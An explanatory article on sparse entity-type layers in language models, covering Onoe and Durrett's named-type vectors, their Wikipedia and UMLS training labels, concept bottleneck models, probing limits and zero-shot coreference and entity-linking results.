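# Sparse entity-type layers for interpretable language representations

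## What problem are readable entity vectors meant to solve?

A sparse entity-type layer is the part of a language model that describes something mentioned in a text (a person, a place, a disease) by scoring it on a long, fixed list of named categories. The scores form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with one position for each category. Language models ordinarily describe things with vectors too, but the positions have no names, so a person who looks at them sees only numbers. *Interpretable Entity Representations through Large-Scale Typing* (Onoe and Durrett, 2020) proposed vectors with named positions as a general-purpose description of entities. *Biomedical Interpretable Entity Representations* (Garcia-Olano, Onoe and colleagues, 2021) applied them to medicine, and *Intermediate Entity-based Sparse Interpretable Representation Learning* (Garcia-Olano, Onoe and colleagues, 2022) placed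 them in the middle of a larger network. The researchers hoped for descriptions that would work about as well as ordinary vectors and that people could also inspect and correct.

### What an encoder returns

In the sentence "The mutation is frequent in thyroid carcinomas," the entity is the disease itself, the words "thyroid carcinomas" are a mention of it, and the rest of the sentence is the context. An entity type is a category an entity can belong to, such as "disease" or "thyroid cancer", and a type inventory is the fixed list of types a model scores.

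Before a program can use the mention, a network called an encoder has to turn the words into an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of text. The type-vector papers use BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), or one of its biomedical variants. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the network processes large amounts of unlabelled text with some words missing and learns to predict them from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on labelled examples of one task, and every parameter (the internal numbers that determine what the network computes) may change. They can also freeze all or part of the network, leaving its parameters unchanged while another part learns.

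Onoe and Durrett give BERT a special marker called CLS (short for "classification"), followed by the mention, a separator and the sentence. BERT returns one vector for each piece of this input, and the vector for the marker, called the CLS vector, serves as a summary of the mention in its context. It has 768 numbers in the base-sized BERT that *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) describes. The CLS vector is dense, meaning that most of its values differ from zero, whereas a sparse vector has values at or close to zero almost everywhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also cites work by Behrendt and colleagues in which other positions and earlier layers held useful context that the CLS vector lacked.

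Dense vectors are useful because similar things tend to get similar vectors, and similarity is easy to compute. The dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts:

a · b = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ  and  cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In 2021, Garcia-Olano and colleagues compared entity vectors to sort mentions from cancer-genetics abstracts into 16 classes. Their system finds the most similar labelled mention and copies its class. With dense vectors, the closest match for "thyroid carcinomas" was "esophageal carcinoma", whose class, Cancer, is correct. But nobody can tell from the numbers in those vectors what the two mentions have in common, so a wrong answer would have been impossible to explain.

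### Probes, and what they leave open

The usual remedy is a probe, or probing classifier, which is a smaller model trained to predict some property from the vectors of a frozen encoder. To find out whether BERT's vectors distinguish diseases from drugs, a researcher collects mentions of known type, computes their CLS vectors and trains a classifier on them. The simplest probe is linear and computes a score w · h + b, where h is the vector and w and b are learned in training. If the probe does well on new mentions, the vectors contain information about whether a mention is a disease or a drug.

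*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong with this inference. The probe may learn the task itself instead of extracting information the encoder already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with control tasks, in which they replaced the true labels with random ones so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity, so a good score from a complex probe may reflect the probe more than the encoder.

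A simple probe does not remove the deeper trouble. Encoder and probe train separately, for different purposes, and nothing ties the information that the probe picks up to the encoder's own predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors. Elazar and colleagues came at the question from the other side, with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed from each vector its component along the probe's direction w,

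h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

repeated this with fresh probes, and then measured how much worse the model predicted words. Some properties that probes decoded easily turned out to matter little. An earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues had pointed the other way: when they shifted a language model's vectors with the help of a probe for grammatical number, the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. So models use some of the information that probes find and not all of it, and the probe's accuracy does not settle which is which.

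Even erasure is more informative when performance drops than when it holds. If performance drops, the information probably mattered, provided the erasure did not damage something else. If it holds, the network may have a second route to the same behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Like *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. They do not dismiss probes, because a use that only requires detection, such as a safety filter, does not depend on whether the model uses the signal.

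A medical experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can differ from the information decodable from its internal vectors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard. Its written answers caught 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its internal vectors separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazard outscored a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues report the difference between these figures as a gap of 53 percentage points, which is hard to interpret because the figures measure different things. The probe may also have partly detected writing style rather than danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient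 messages. A probe that could only tell these two kinds of writing apart would already reach an AUROC of about 83%.

### Putting the names in first

The alternative is to choose the names before training and make the network's own representation match them. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, describes this as a choice between finding concepts in a finished model and designing them into the model. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test that requires the readable components to lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the answer. A probe fails this test because deleting it doesn't affect the model's answer.

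Onoe and Durrett added a layer on top of the CLS vector. It computes a score for every type in the inventory and passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each value in the resulting type vector is the model's estimate of the probability that the entity belongs to the corresponding type. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so "sparse" here means that almost all values are negligible. In 2022, Garcia-Olano and colleagues found that for pairs of sentences from biomedical papers, about 34 of 68,304 types scored above 0.01 and about eight, few enough for a person to read, scored above 0.1.

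The dot product becomes readable too, since each term in the sum now belongs to a type. In one case, the system gave a wrong answer because, with type vectors in place of dense ones, the most similar labelled mention to "thyroid carcinomas" was "thyroid", whose class is Organ. The researchers could then look up which types had produced the match. "Thyroid" had too low a score on the type "thyroid cancer" compared with "esophageal carcinoma", and a noisy type with the unhelpful name "rtt" contributed more than it should have. Even "medullary thyroid carcinoma" scored lower on "thyroid cancer" than "esophageal carcinoma" did. A dimension evidently doesn't always behave as its name suggests, but a person can notice a bad value under a known name and work on it.

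### Concept bottleneck models

Outside the study of entities, the best-known version of this idea is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to k concept values and f maps those values to the answer. They used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, to grade knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that value, and f then computes a new grade.

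Koh and colleagues also compared building concepts into a model with looking for them afterwards. Linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. But the ordinary classifier was better at identifying species, misidentifying 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together misidentified 19.9%, and one whose two halves learned separately misidentified 24.0%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary model.

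An entity-type layer resembles the first half of such a model, a comparison Garcia-Olano and colleagues made in 2022. The most visible difference is scale. Those models had 10 or 112 concepts, while Onoe and Durrett had inventories of about 10,000 and 60,000 types, and the biomedical version had 68,304. Nobody can label millions of mentions by hand with that many types, so the larger inventories rely on automatic labels. For example, when a Wikipedia sentence contains a link, Onoe and Durrett treat the linked words as the mention and the categories of the linked page as its types. This gave them about 6 million training examples, and a similar procedure gave the biomedical model more than 37 million.

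The purpose also differs. Koh and colleagues chose their concepts for one task, and a list of wing colours doesn't help with reading x-rays. A type inventory is meant to serve many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind during training. The models of 2020 and 2021 therefore had no trained second half. They produced type vectors, which were compared using a dot product or cosine similarity. Fine-tuning the layer on a task would have destroyed the link between dimensions and names, a problem that the 2022 model, ItsIRL, addresses.

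Inexpensive labels, like those in the bird data, may not fit the individual example. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that annotators originally marked 312 attributes on each photograph. The version researchers normally use keeps 112 and gives every picture of a species the same values, decided by majority vote, so a picture can have wing attributes even when the wing is out of view. Similarly, Wikipedia categories belong to the page rather than the sentence, so a politician who once played tennis keeps the category "tennis player" in a sentence about a budget vote. Training on such labels partly rewards a model for recognising the entity and recalling its categories instead of inferring its type from the context. (Onoe and Durrett's smaller inventory avoids this problem because it comes with about 6,000 examples that people annotated in context.)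 Both designs, like probes, also require somebody to decide beforehand which properties to name.

### From word vectors to concept layers

Researchers wanted word vectors with readable dimensions before BERT existed. Murphy and colleagues built sparse, non-negative word vectors in 2012, and Faruqui and colleagues introduced another method in 2015. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to convert standard 300-dimensional word vectors into vectors with 1,000 dimensions, most of them inactive for any given word. These dimensions were not named in advance, so a reader interprets one by looking at the words that score highest on it. For one of the strongest dimensions of "mathematics", those words were "intelligence, government, foreign, security" in the original vectors and "mathematical, equations, theory, quantum" in the SPINE vectors. Each word had the same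 vector in every sentence.

In 2018, BERT made vectors depend on context, and Choi and colleagues published the hand-annotated data behind the inventory of about 10,000 types. Onoe and Durrett's type vectors and Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models both appeared in 2020, followed by the biomedical type vectors in 2021 and ItsIRL in 2022. Most of the activity then moved to concept bottlenecks for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists among its predecessors the Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues (2024), which classify texts through plain-language concepts, and the concept bottleneck language models of Sun and colleagues (2025).

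By 2026 researchers were building named concepts into models that generate text. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several designs with 623 concepts in very small language models of 5 to 10 million parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts, about half as many as the biomedical type inventory of 2021. *Gated Concept Adapters* (November 2026) spreads its concept layers over several depths of the network. Its dimensions are learned during training, so in that respect it is closer to SPINE than to a type inventory.

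## How does a language model score a mention on thousands of named types?

Onoe and Durrett's encoder consists of BERT with a single layer on top, called the type layer. Garcia-Olano and colleagues kept this architecture for the biomedical version but changed the BERT variant, the types and the training data. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and most of the difficulty is in finding millions of correctly labeled examples.

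### From a sentence to a type vector

BERT receives the mention followed by the whole sentence, so the mention normally appears twice in the input. The input doesn't mark where in the sentence the mention occurs. This rarely matters for "thyroid carcinomas", but if "he" refers to two different men in one sentence, both mentions produce the same input and therefore the same type vector.

The vector at the CLS marker, written h, has 1,024 numbers in the large version of BERT that Onoe and Durrett used. The type layer holds a matrix E with one row for each type, and each row also has 1,024 numbers. To score a type, the model computes the dot product of its row with h. It then passes every score through the sigmoid σ:

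t = σ(E h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns a score of 0 into 0.5, large positive scores into values near 1, and large negative scores into values near 0. Classifiers that must choose one answer usually use a softmax instead, which makes all the values add up to 1, so raising the score for "disease" would lower the value for "cancer". With a separate sigmoid for each type, a mention can have values close to 1 for both.

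The model can handle so many types because it computes all the scores in one matrix multiplication. The matrix E has about 10 million numbers for the inventory of 10,000 types and about 60 million for the inventory of 60,000, compared with 340 million in BERT-large. Some other designs run the network again for every type, with the type's name as part of the input. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Modeling Label Correlations for Ultra-Fine Entity Typing* that a model that scores all types at once could compete with the best system that scores them separately, while running thousands of times faster.

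This scoring is fast, but it doesn't use the types' names. The row for "disease" is 1,024 numbers that represent disease only because engineers attach that label to certain training examples. If they had swapped the labels "disease" and "organ" throughout the data, training would have gone just as smoothly and produced a model with the two names reversed.

### A worked example

Suppose that h has only two numbers, (2, −1), for the mention "thyroid carcinomas", and that the inventory has four types. "Disease" has the row (1.5, −1), so its score is 1.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 4. The other types work the same way:

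| Type | Row of E | Score | Value in t | Correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disease | (1.5, −1) | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| cancer | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.13 |
| organ | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| protein | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last column is the binary cross-entropy, a measure of how far each value lies from the correct label. It equals −log t if the type applies and −log(1 − t) if it doesn't, with natural logarithms. The four losses add up to about 0.89, and "organ" accounts for more than three quarters of that, because a value of 0.50 leaves the question open where the answer should be no. For a whole dataset, the loss is the sum over all examples i and all types j, where t* is the correct label:

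L = − Σᵢ Σⱼ [ t*ᵢⱼ log tᵢⱼ + (1 − t*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − tᵢⱼ) ]

Training lowers this sum in small steps. With a sigmoid and this loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the value minus the correct label, so it is 0.50 for "organ" and only −0.02 for "disease". A step of size 0.1 changes the row for "organ" from (0.5, 1) to (0.4, 1.05), which lowers its score for this mention from 0 to −0.25 and its value from 0.50 to 0.44.

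BERT's parameters change in the same step. In the example, the loss falls fastest if the second number in h becomes more negative, which lowers the scores for "organ" and "protein" and slightly raises the score for "disease". Onoe and Durrett used a step size fifty times as large for E as for BERT, which makes sense because E has no pre-training to preserve. Training took a week on one graphics processor.

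If a value of 0.88 on "cancer" were a probability in the everyday sense, about 88 of every 100 mentions with that value would be cancers. The procedure doesn't guarantee this. Onoe and Durrett explicitly assume it, citing earlier work in which the outputs of other BERT-based models had roughly this property.

### What independent decisions leave out

The loss treats each type as a separate yes-or-no question. All types share an encoder, so training on "cancer" also changes h, the vector from which the model scores "disease". But once h is fixed, the model scores each type independently. It can therefore give a mention 0.9 on "cancer" and 0.1 on "disease", although every cancer is a disease.

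*Imposing Label-Relational Inductive Bias for Extremely Fine-Grained Entity Typing* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows such contradictions in the output of an earlier model that decided on each type independently. The model assigned both "person" and "television program" to a mention in a sentence about the wrestler Big Show, and labelled the word "March" in a championship's dates as both a month and an event. Deciding independently leaves out two kinds of relation between types. Some types imply others, as "criminal" implies "person", and some make others unlikely, as "criminal" does "police officer".

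Jiang and colleagues measured how much restoring the lost relations between types improves predictions. They began with a classifier almost identical to Onoe and Durrett's, except that it puts the sentence before the mention and uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They then added a term for each pair of types that expresses how well the two go together, and had the model revise each type's value over a few rounds, based on the values of the others. They measured precision (the share of predicted types that are correct), recall (the share of correct types that the model predicts) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. F1 rose from 43.8 to 47.0, mostly because recall rose from 40.4 to 45.5. The same additions raised the F1 of their strongest starting model by only one point, from 49.6 to 50.6.

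Some of this gain may come from outside information about what the type names mean, rather than from the relations themselves. A full table of pairs for 10,331 types would take more than 400 million parameters, so Jiang and colleagues derived the pair terms from existing word vectors for the type names. The plain type layer has no such information.

Ignoring the relations between types also distorts comparisons, because a cluster of overlapping types counts several times. This problem arose in entity linking, the task of deciding which known entity a mention refers to. In *Fine-Grained Entity Typing for Domain Independent Entity Linking*, Onoe and Durrett (2019) chose among Wikipedia pages by adding up a mention's values on each page's categories. In one example, the page "Big Bang" scored 1.75 and "Big Bang Theory" scored 0.6. They recognised that this method unfairly favours pages with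 many correlated categories, but the more principled methods they tried worked no better.

Each value in a type vector depends only on h and its own row, so it is easy to trace. But because the values are independent, a person who corrects "president" to 1 must also remember to correct "politician".

### Labels from people

The smaller inventory and its hand-labelled examples come from UFET (ultra-fine entity typing). Choi, Levy and colleagues (2018) created it in *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing* because existing lists of types were too coarse. In one earlier dataset, annotators had marked about half of the mentions as "other". For UFET, five crowd workers saw each mention in its sentence and had to choose at least one general type and two specific ones from about 10,000 common noun phrases. A program added synonyms and broader terms from the dictionary database WordNet. Five other workers then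 checked each type, and the dataset kept those that at least three of them accepted.

The types describe an entity's role in the sentence. In "Bill Gates has donated billions to eradicate malaria", the mention "Bill Gates" should get "philanthropist" rather than "inventor". About 40% of the mentions are pronouns, which reveal almost nothing by themselves, and only 22% are names.

Pairs of workers agreed on 85% of their judgements, but people who give the same answer most of the time will often agree by chance. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.47, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Whether a fine-grained type fits a mention is therefore often a matter of opinion, even among human labellers.

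A bigger problem is that most of the types have no hand-labelled examples. The inventory has 9 general types, 121 fine ones and 10,201 ultra-fine ones, but only about 2,300 of the ultra-fine types occur in the roughly 6,000 hand-labelled examples. Choi and colleagues filled the gap with automatic labels, which supplied examples of every type. For their type vectors, Onoe and Durrett instead report training on 5,500 of the hand-labelled examples and keeping the other 500 for validation. If they added nothing else, about 7,900 named dimensions had no positive examples, and training could only push their values towards zero. The model could then draw far fewer distinctions than the inventory has types.

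### Labels from Wikipedia

Onoe and Durrett had already found a way to get far more training examples in their work on entity linking. They discuss a sentence about a developer who created "Ant", a tool for building software. Wikipedia links on the word "Ant" lead to the insect 96% of the time and to the software 0.8% of the time, so a model that learns to predict pages will tend to choose the insect. But many pages have the category "software", and a sentence about a developer makes that category easy to predict.

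Onoe and Durrett collected 88 million links from a March 2019 copy of English Wikipedia. The categories of the linked pages are often too specific. For example, the page for New York City has "Cities in New York (state)" but no plain "Cities". They therefore split each category just before its first preposition, broke the first part into single words and kept the second part whole. "Cities in New York (state)" then also yields "Cities" and "in New York (state)", and "Populated places established in 1624" yields "Populated", "places", "established" and "in 1624".

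The original categories stay in the list alongside the pieces. The pieces give the model general types that Wikipedia lacks, but also dimensions called "established" and "places", whose names describe almost nothing.

Wikipedia has more than a million categories. For their 2020 type vectors, Onoe and Durrett kept the 60,000 most frequent types after splitting the categories. Besides the 6 million mentions in context, they made 2 million examples from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each example uses the page's title as the mention and up to 100 words on either side as the context. A separate model trained on these examples turns an entity's description into a type vector. Both models use the same 60,000 types, so a program can directly compare a mention in a news story with the descriptions of the entities it might refer to.

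Choi and colleagues checked the accuracy of similar labels, using 100 examples from each of their automatic sources. They judged 77.6% of the labels from linked knowledge-base entries correct, and 77.7% of those from the first sentences of Wikipedia pages, such as "Roger Federer is a Swiss professional tennis player". For labels from the mention's main noun, such as "chairman" for "the incumbent chairman of the African Union", the figure was 80.4%. These labels differ from Wikipedia's categories, but those from knowledge-base entries are also assigned without considering the sentence the mention appears in.

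Missing labels are also a problem. The loss treats every unlisted type as wrong, so if "organ" in the worked example were correct but missing from the labels, training would still lower its value. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the types into general, fine and ultra-fine groups and computing the loss only for groups with at least one listed type. An example labelled only "inventor" then does not count against "person". The type vectors of 2020 and 2021 were trained with the plain sum of the loss over all types.

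Another remedy is to repair the labels before training. Onoe and Durrett (2019), in *Learning to Denoise Distantly-Labeled Data for Entity Typing*, trained one model to discard useless examples and another to correct the labels of the rest. They trained both on hand-labelled examples that they had deliberately corrupted. On UFET, training on the repaired data worked better than training on the raw data. They describe no such repair for the 6 million Wikipedia examples.

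### The biomedical pipeline

Garcia-Olano and colleagues needed types for genes, drugs and diseases. They chose Wikipedia's categories over a specialist vocabulary because Wikipedia offered more, and more varied, types for each mention. Their text contained no Wikipedia links, so they connected it to the categories through the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines about 200 medical vocabularies into some 3 million concepts.

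The researchers started with 461,404 titles and abstracts on cancer drugs from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The topic came from a larger project on new uses for generic drugs. The SciSpacy software marked the mentions and proposed UMLS concepts for each, with a confidence score. A published mapping linked about 248,000 of the 3 million concepts to Wikipedia pages. For the rest, the researchers searched for the words of the mention with a program called SLING, which supplied about 12.5% of the final mappings.

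One example is the mention "phase II clinical trial", from a sentence about "BNC105, a phase II clinical trial vascular disrupting agent". SciSpacy proposed six concepts for it, all above the minimum score of 0.8. "Phase 2 Clinical Trials" and "Clinical Trial, Phase II" both scored 0.9999. The rule for near-ties excluded the other four, the highest of which, "Phase 3 Clinical Trials", scored 0.9496.

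"Phase 2 Clinical Trials" maps to the Wikipedia page on the phases of clinical research, whose categories include "Clinical research" and "Design of experiments". "Clinical Trial, Phase II" has no page in the mapping, so SLING searched for one and returned the types "Clinical trial", "Scientific control", "Medicine", "Topical medication", "Observational study" and "Literature". The training example combines both lists. Most of these types are reasonable, but a clinical trial is not a topical medication, and nothing in the sentence suggests one. Training on this example still raises the model's value for "Topical medication" on this mention.

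Every category in the resulting 37.4 million examples became a type, for a total of 68,304 types. Garcia-Olano and colleagues used 31.3 million of the examples for training and the rest for validation and testing. They also released the examples, the training code and three trained models, so other researchers can check the labels and the type vectors.

To assess the data, four experts in biomedicine and machine learning rated 500 random examples on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.13, and the experts' individual averages ranged only from 4.01 to 4.20. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.69, well above the figure for UFET, and 77% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

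These are good results for an automatic pipeline, but the experts rated only how well a mention matched its Wikipedia page, not the categories that came with the page. An expert could justly give the page on the phases of clinical research a 5 for "phase II clinical trial" without judging the category "Topical medication". Nobody could use the ratings to spot a category that is useless on every page, either. The 25 most frequent types in the data include "nitrous oxide" and "articles containing video clips", along with "disease", "protein" and "gene". Wikipedia's editors use the label "articles containing video clips" to keep track of pages, not to describe what an entity is.

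### How the labels would be made now

A researcher building a type layer today could ask a large language model what each mention refers to instead of relying on Wikipedia. The model can take the sentence into account, whereas a page's categories are the same wherever the entity is mentioned. Running a large model on every mention would be expensive, so the usual approach is to have it label a training set once and then train a small model on those labels.

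Golde, Haller and Akbik (2025) did this in *FiNERweb* for named entity recognition, the task of finding the entities in a text and naming their types. They selected about 225,000 passages in 91 languages and had two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma3-27B, list the mentions in each passage and their types. They discarded any mention that did not appear word for word in the passage. Where the two models marked roughly the same words, the researchers compared the vectors of the two type names and joined the names if they were close enough, so "person" and "human" became "person / human".

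The merged result has 235,000 distinct labels, more than the number of passages. GPT-4o mini had used 28,400 and Gemma3-27B 134,000, so at least 70,000 of the final labels must be combinations created by the merging. A type layer needs a fixed inventory, and if it used this list, many of its dimensions would mean nearly the same thing. Golde and colleagues describe this problem for translated labels, where common training methods count the Spanish "persona" as a wrong answer if the label is "person". The same would happen with "human". Someone would first have to group the synonyms, which would replace the work Onoe and Durrett did on Wikipedia's categories.

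*GLiNER-BioMed* (2025) takes a similar approach in biomedicine. It uses a generative language model to label text from PubMed, clinical-trial records, drug labels and patents, a much wider range than abstracts on cancer drugs.

The evidence on the quality of such labels is mixed, partly because much of it comes from other language models. Golde and colleagues had Qwen3-235B check the labels, and it marked about 6% as wrong and noted missing labels amounting to another 6%. In *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 assigned types to the entries of a knowledge graph, a database of facts about entities, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 98.03% of 3,000 assignments appropriate. However, DeepSeek-V3 typed the entities without seeing them in a sentence, and a vague type like "person" would count as appropriate for any human being.

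*Universal NER v2* (2026) gave language models the same guidelines as human annotators and found that the models' labels were not yet as good. On one set of English sentences, people marked 682 entities and a GPT model marked 1,262, apparently because it included general references to organisations as well as names. This error matters less for a type layer, because UFET deliberately includes pronouns and common nouns.

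The most direct test is UFET itself. Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative-UFET*, gave two open models 15 worked examples and asked for every type that the text supports, both broad and specific. Llama3.3-70B reached an F1 of 42.5 and Qwen3-32B only 29.6. Both are below the 50.6 that Jiang and colleagues reached in 2022 with a much smaller model trained for the task. The benchmark may explain part of the shortfall, because Choi and colleagues designed its labels to be accurate rather than complete, so a model loses precision when it lists a correct type that the crowd workers left out. Both models are also well behind the best of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

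Gupta and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B write a ten-sentence story around each original sentence, varying the entity's type as the story went on. With these stories, Llama's score rose to 49.6 and Qwen's to 42.2. Qwen3-32B was not given the correct types, so the stories contained only what it inferred or invented from the sentence. The gain may resemble the one from having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The original surrounding text from the source documents did not help Llama, which scored 41.7 with it. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the stories also differ in length and vocabulary, and they did not separate these effects.

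Rare entities remain difficult, especially for models that rely only on what they learned in pre-training. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) sorted UFET's mentions into four groups by the number of web pages that contain them. These models did worse on rare mentions, and larger versions of Qwen3 showed the same pattern as smaller ones. Systems that also used knowledge about the type names did better, in that their scores fell less on rare mentions. The best of them, which decides whether a statement such as "this is a politician" follows from the sentence, scored 45.6 on the rarest group and 54.2 on the most common one.

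The groups differ in more than rarity, however. A typical mention in the rarest group is "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", and in the most common group it is "the film". Long phrases have few exact matches on the web even when they describe familiar things, so phrase complexity may explain some of the difference. Still, a biomedical inventory includes many rare diseases and little-studied genes, and experts would most need to check a language model's labels for those mentions.

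## How well do the type vectors work without fine-tuning?

Onoe and Durrett wanted type vectors to be useful without training on the task at hand. In their tests, they used only cosine similarity with the type vectors, but trained a classifier on the BERT vectors with thousands of examples of the task. The type vectors did about as well at deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing, and better at deciding which Wikipedia page a mention refers to. Fully supervised systems still did much better, and much of the gain over plain BERT may come from the extra training rather than from the named dimensions.

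### Two tasks solved by similarity

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2019) set up both tasks in *EntEval* as tests of entity vectors. In coreference, a program has to decide whether two mentions in the same or neighbouring sentences refer to the same entity. For example, one sentence reports Dell's revenues and the next begins with "The company". The program computes a type vector for each mention and answers yes if the vectors' cosine similarity is above 0.5. This works if the encoder gives "Dell" a high value on "company" rather than on "person". Chen and colleagues chose the pairs so that similar wording doesn't help predict the answer, and guessing is right about half the time.

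Types are better at ruling out a match than at confirming one. If a sentence mentions Dell and one of its competitors, both are companies, so only finer types can distinguish their vectors.

In disambiguation, the program chooses the right Wikipedia page for a mention from a list of candidates. "China" in a headline about a soccer defeat means the national soccer team, but the candidates also include the country and porcelain. The program computes one type vector for the mention and one for each candidate's description, then picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the mention's. The CoNLL-YAGO test uses news stories and up to 30 candidates per mention. A second test, which Onoe and Durrett made from WikilinksNED, uses more varied web text and three candidates per mention.

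The baselines use frozen dense vectors from BERT, an older network called ELMo, or KnowBert, a version of BERT with a built-in entity linker. A linear classifier receives the two vectors and their position-by-position products and absolute differences. In disambiguation, the baselines also use how often Wikipedia links with the same words lead to each page.

| Test | Type vectors | Trained baselines | Without reading the context |
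|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 80.2% | 80.6% (BERT-base), 81.5% (KnowBert) | about 50% |
| CoNLL-YAGO | 84.8% | 74.8% (BERT-large) | 58.2% |
| WikilinksNED | 75.6% | 71.6% (ELMo), 71.3% (KnowBert) | 64.6% |

The coreference result is effectively a tie with BERT-base, since the 0.4-point difference is about 30 of roughly 7,800 pairs. On WikilinksNED, the 4-point lead is 40 of 1,000 mentions.

The ten-point lead on CoNLL-YAGO is too large to be chance, but the baselines were weak. BERT-large scored 74.8% when it represented each candidate by its name and only 64.6% when it used the description, so the classifier could not make good use of the extra text. The type model also had more information. Onoe and Durrett added the document's title and first sentence to its input, and Chen and colleagues do not describe doing this for the baselines. The type model's description encoder was also trained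 on the opening paragraphs of 2 million Wikipedia pages, probably including many of the candidates. Onoe and Durrett acknowledge that some of the typing accuracy may come from memorising common entities, but argue that this is acceptable if the vectors also work for less common ones.

Supervised systems of the time reached about 95% on CoNLL-YAGO. The type vectors made roughly three times as many errors, but they needed no labeled news stories.

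By 2026, large language models could also do this without training on the task. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, gave GPT-5.4-mini a passage and up to 16 candidate pages and asked it to pick one. On AIDA, a test from the same news corpus as CoNLL-YAGO, the model scored 89.1 with candidates from a keyword search and 92.3 with candidates from a trained retriever. These scores are not directly comparable with 84.8%, because the candidate lists differ. Polat and colleagues' task was, if anything, harder, because their keyword search missed the correct page for about 8% of the mentions, whereas Chen and colleagues made sure that it was on the list.

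Even so, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly took "England" to mean the country in reports of football matches, the same kind of error as reading "China" as the country. Type vectors make this mistake easier to diagnose, because a person can check whether the mention scored high on "football".

Smaller models can do well too. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score candidates one at a time, and it reached 86.9% on AIDA. They found that reasoning before answering helped very little when a model had trained on similar text, but a great deal when both the subject area and the entities were new. Their scoring model has to run once for every candidate, while a type encoder runs once for the mention and the candidates' vectors can be computed in advance.

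### How many types does a task need?

A vector with 60,000 positions is expensive to store and compare, and most of its types are irrelevant to any one task. Onoe and Durrett therefore gave each type j a weight wⱼ in the similarity between two type vectors a and b:

sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ bⱼ

For cosine similarity, Onoe and Durrett also used the same weights to compute the vectors' lengths, and kept every weight between 0 and 1. They learned the weights from labelled examples of the task, adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, Σⱼ |wⱼ|. A weight stays above zero only if it lowers the error on the task by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty set about 20% to 35% of the weights to zero. To shrink the inventory further, they kept only the types with the largest weights.

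Cutting the number of types from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered coreference accuracy on the validation data from 80.1% to 78.9%. For CoNLL-YAGO, cutting it from 60,000 to 5,000 lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 85.0%, or about 14 mentions out of 4,800.

The coreference result is less surprising than it looks because the model had probably never learned to predict many of the 9,000 discarded types. Onoe and Durrett used the model trained on UFET's hand-labelled examples, in which more than three quarters of the types may never occur. The Wikipedia types all had training examples, so the CoNLL-YAGO result is better evidence that a narrow subject area needs only a small part of a general type inventory. But choosing that part requires labelled data, so the reduced vectors no longer work without training on the task.

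### Biomedical text, and what happens with more labels

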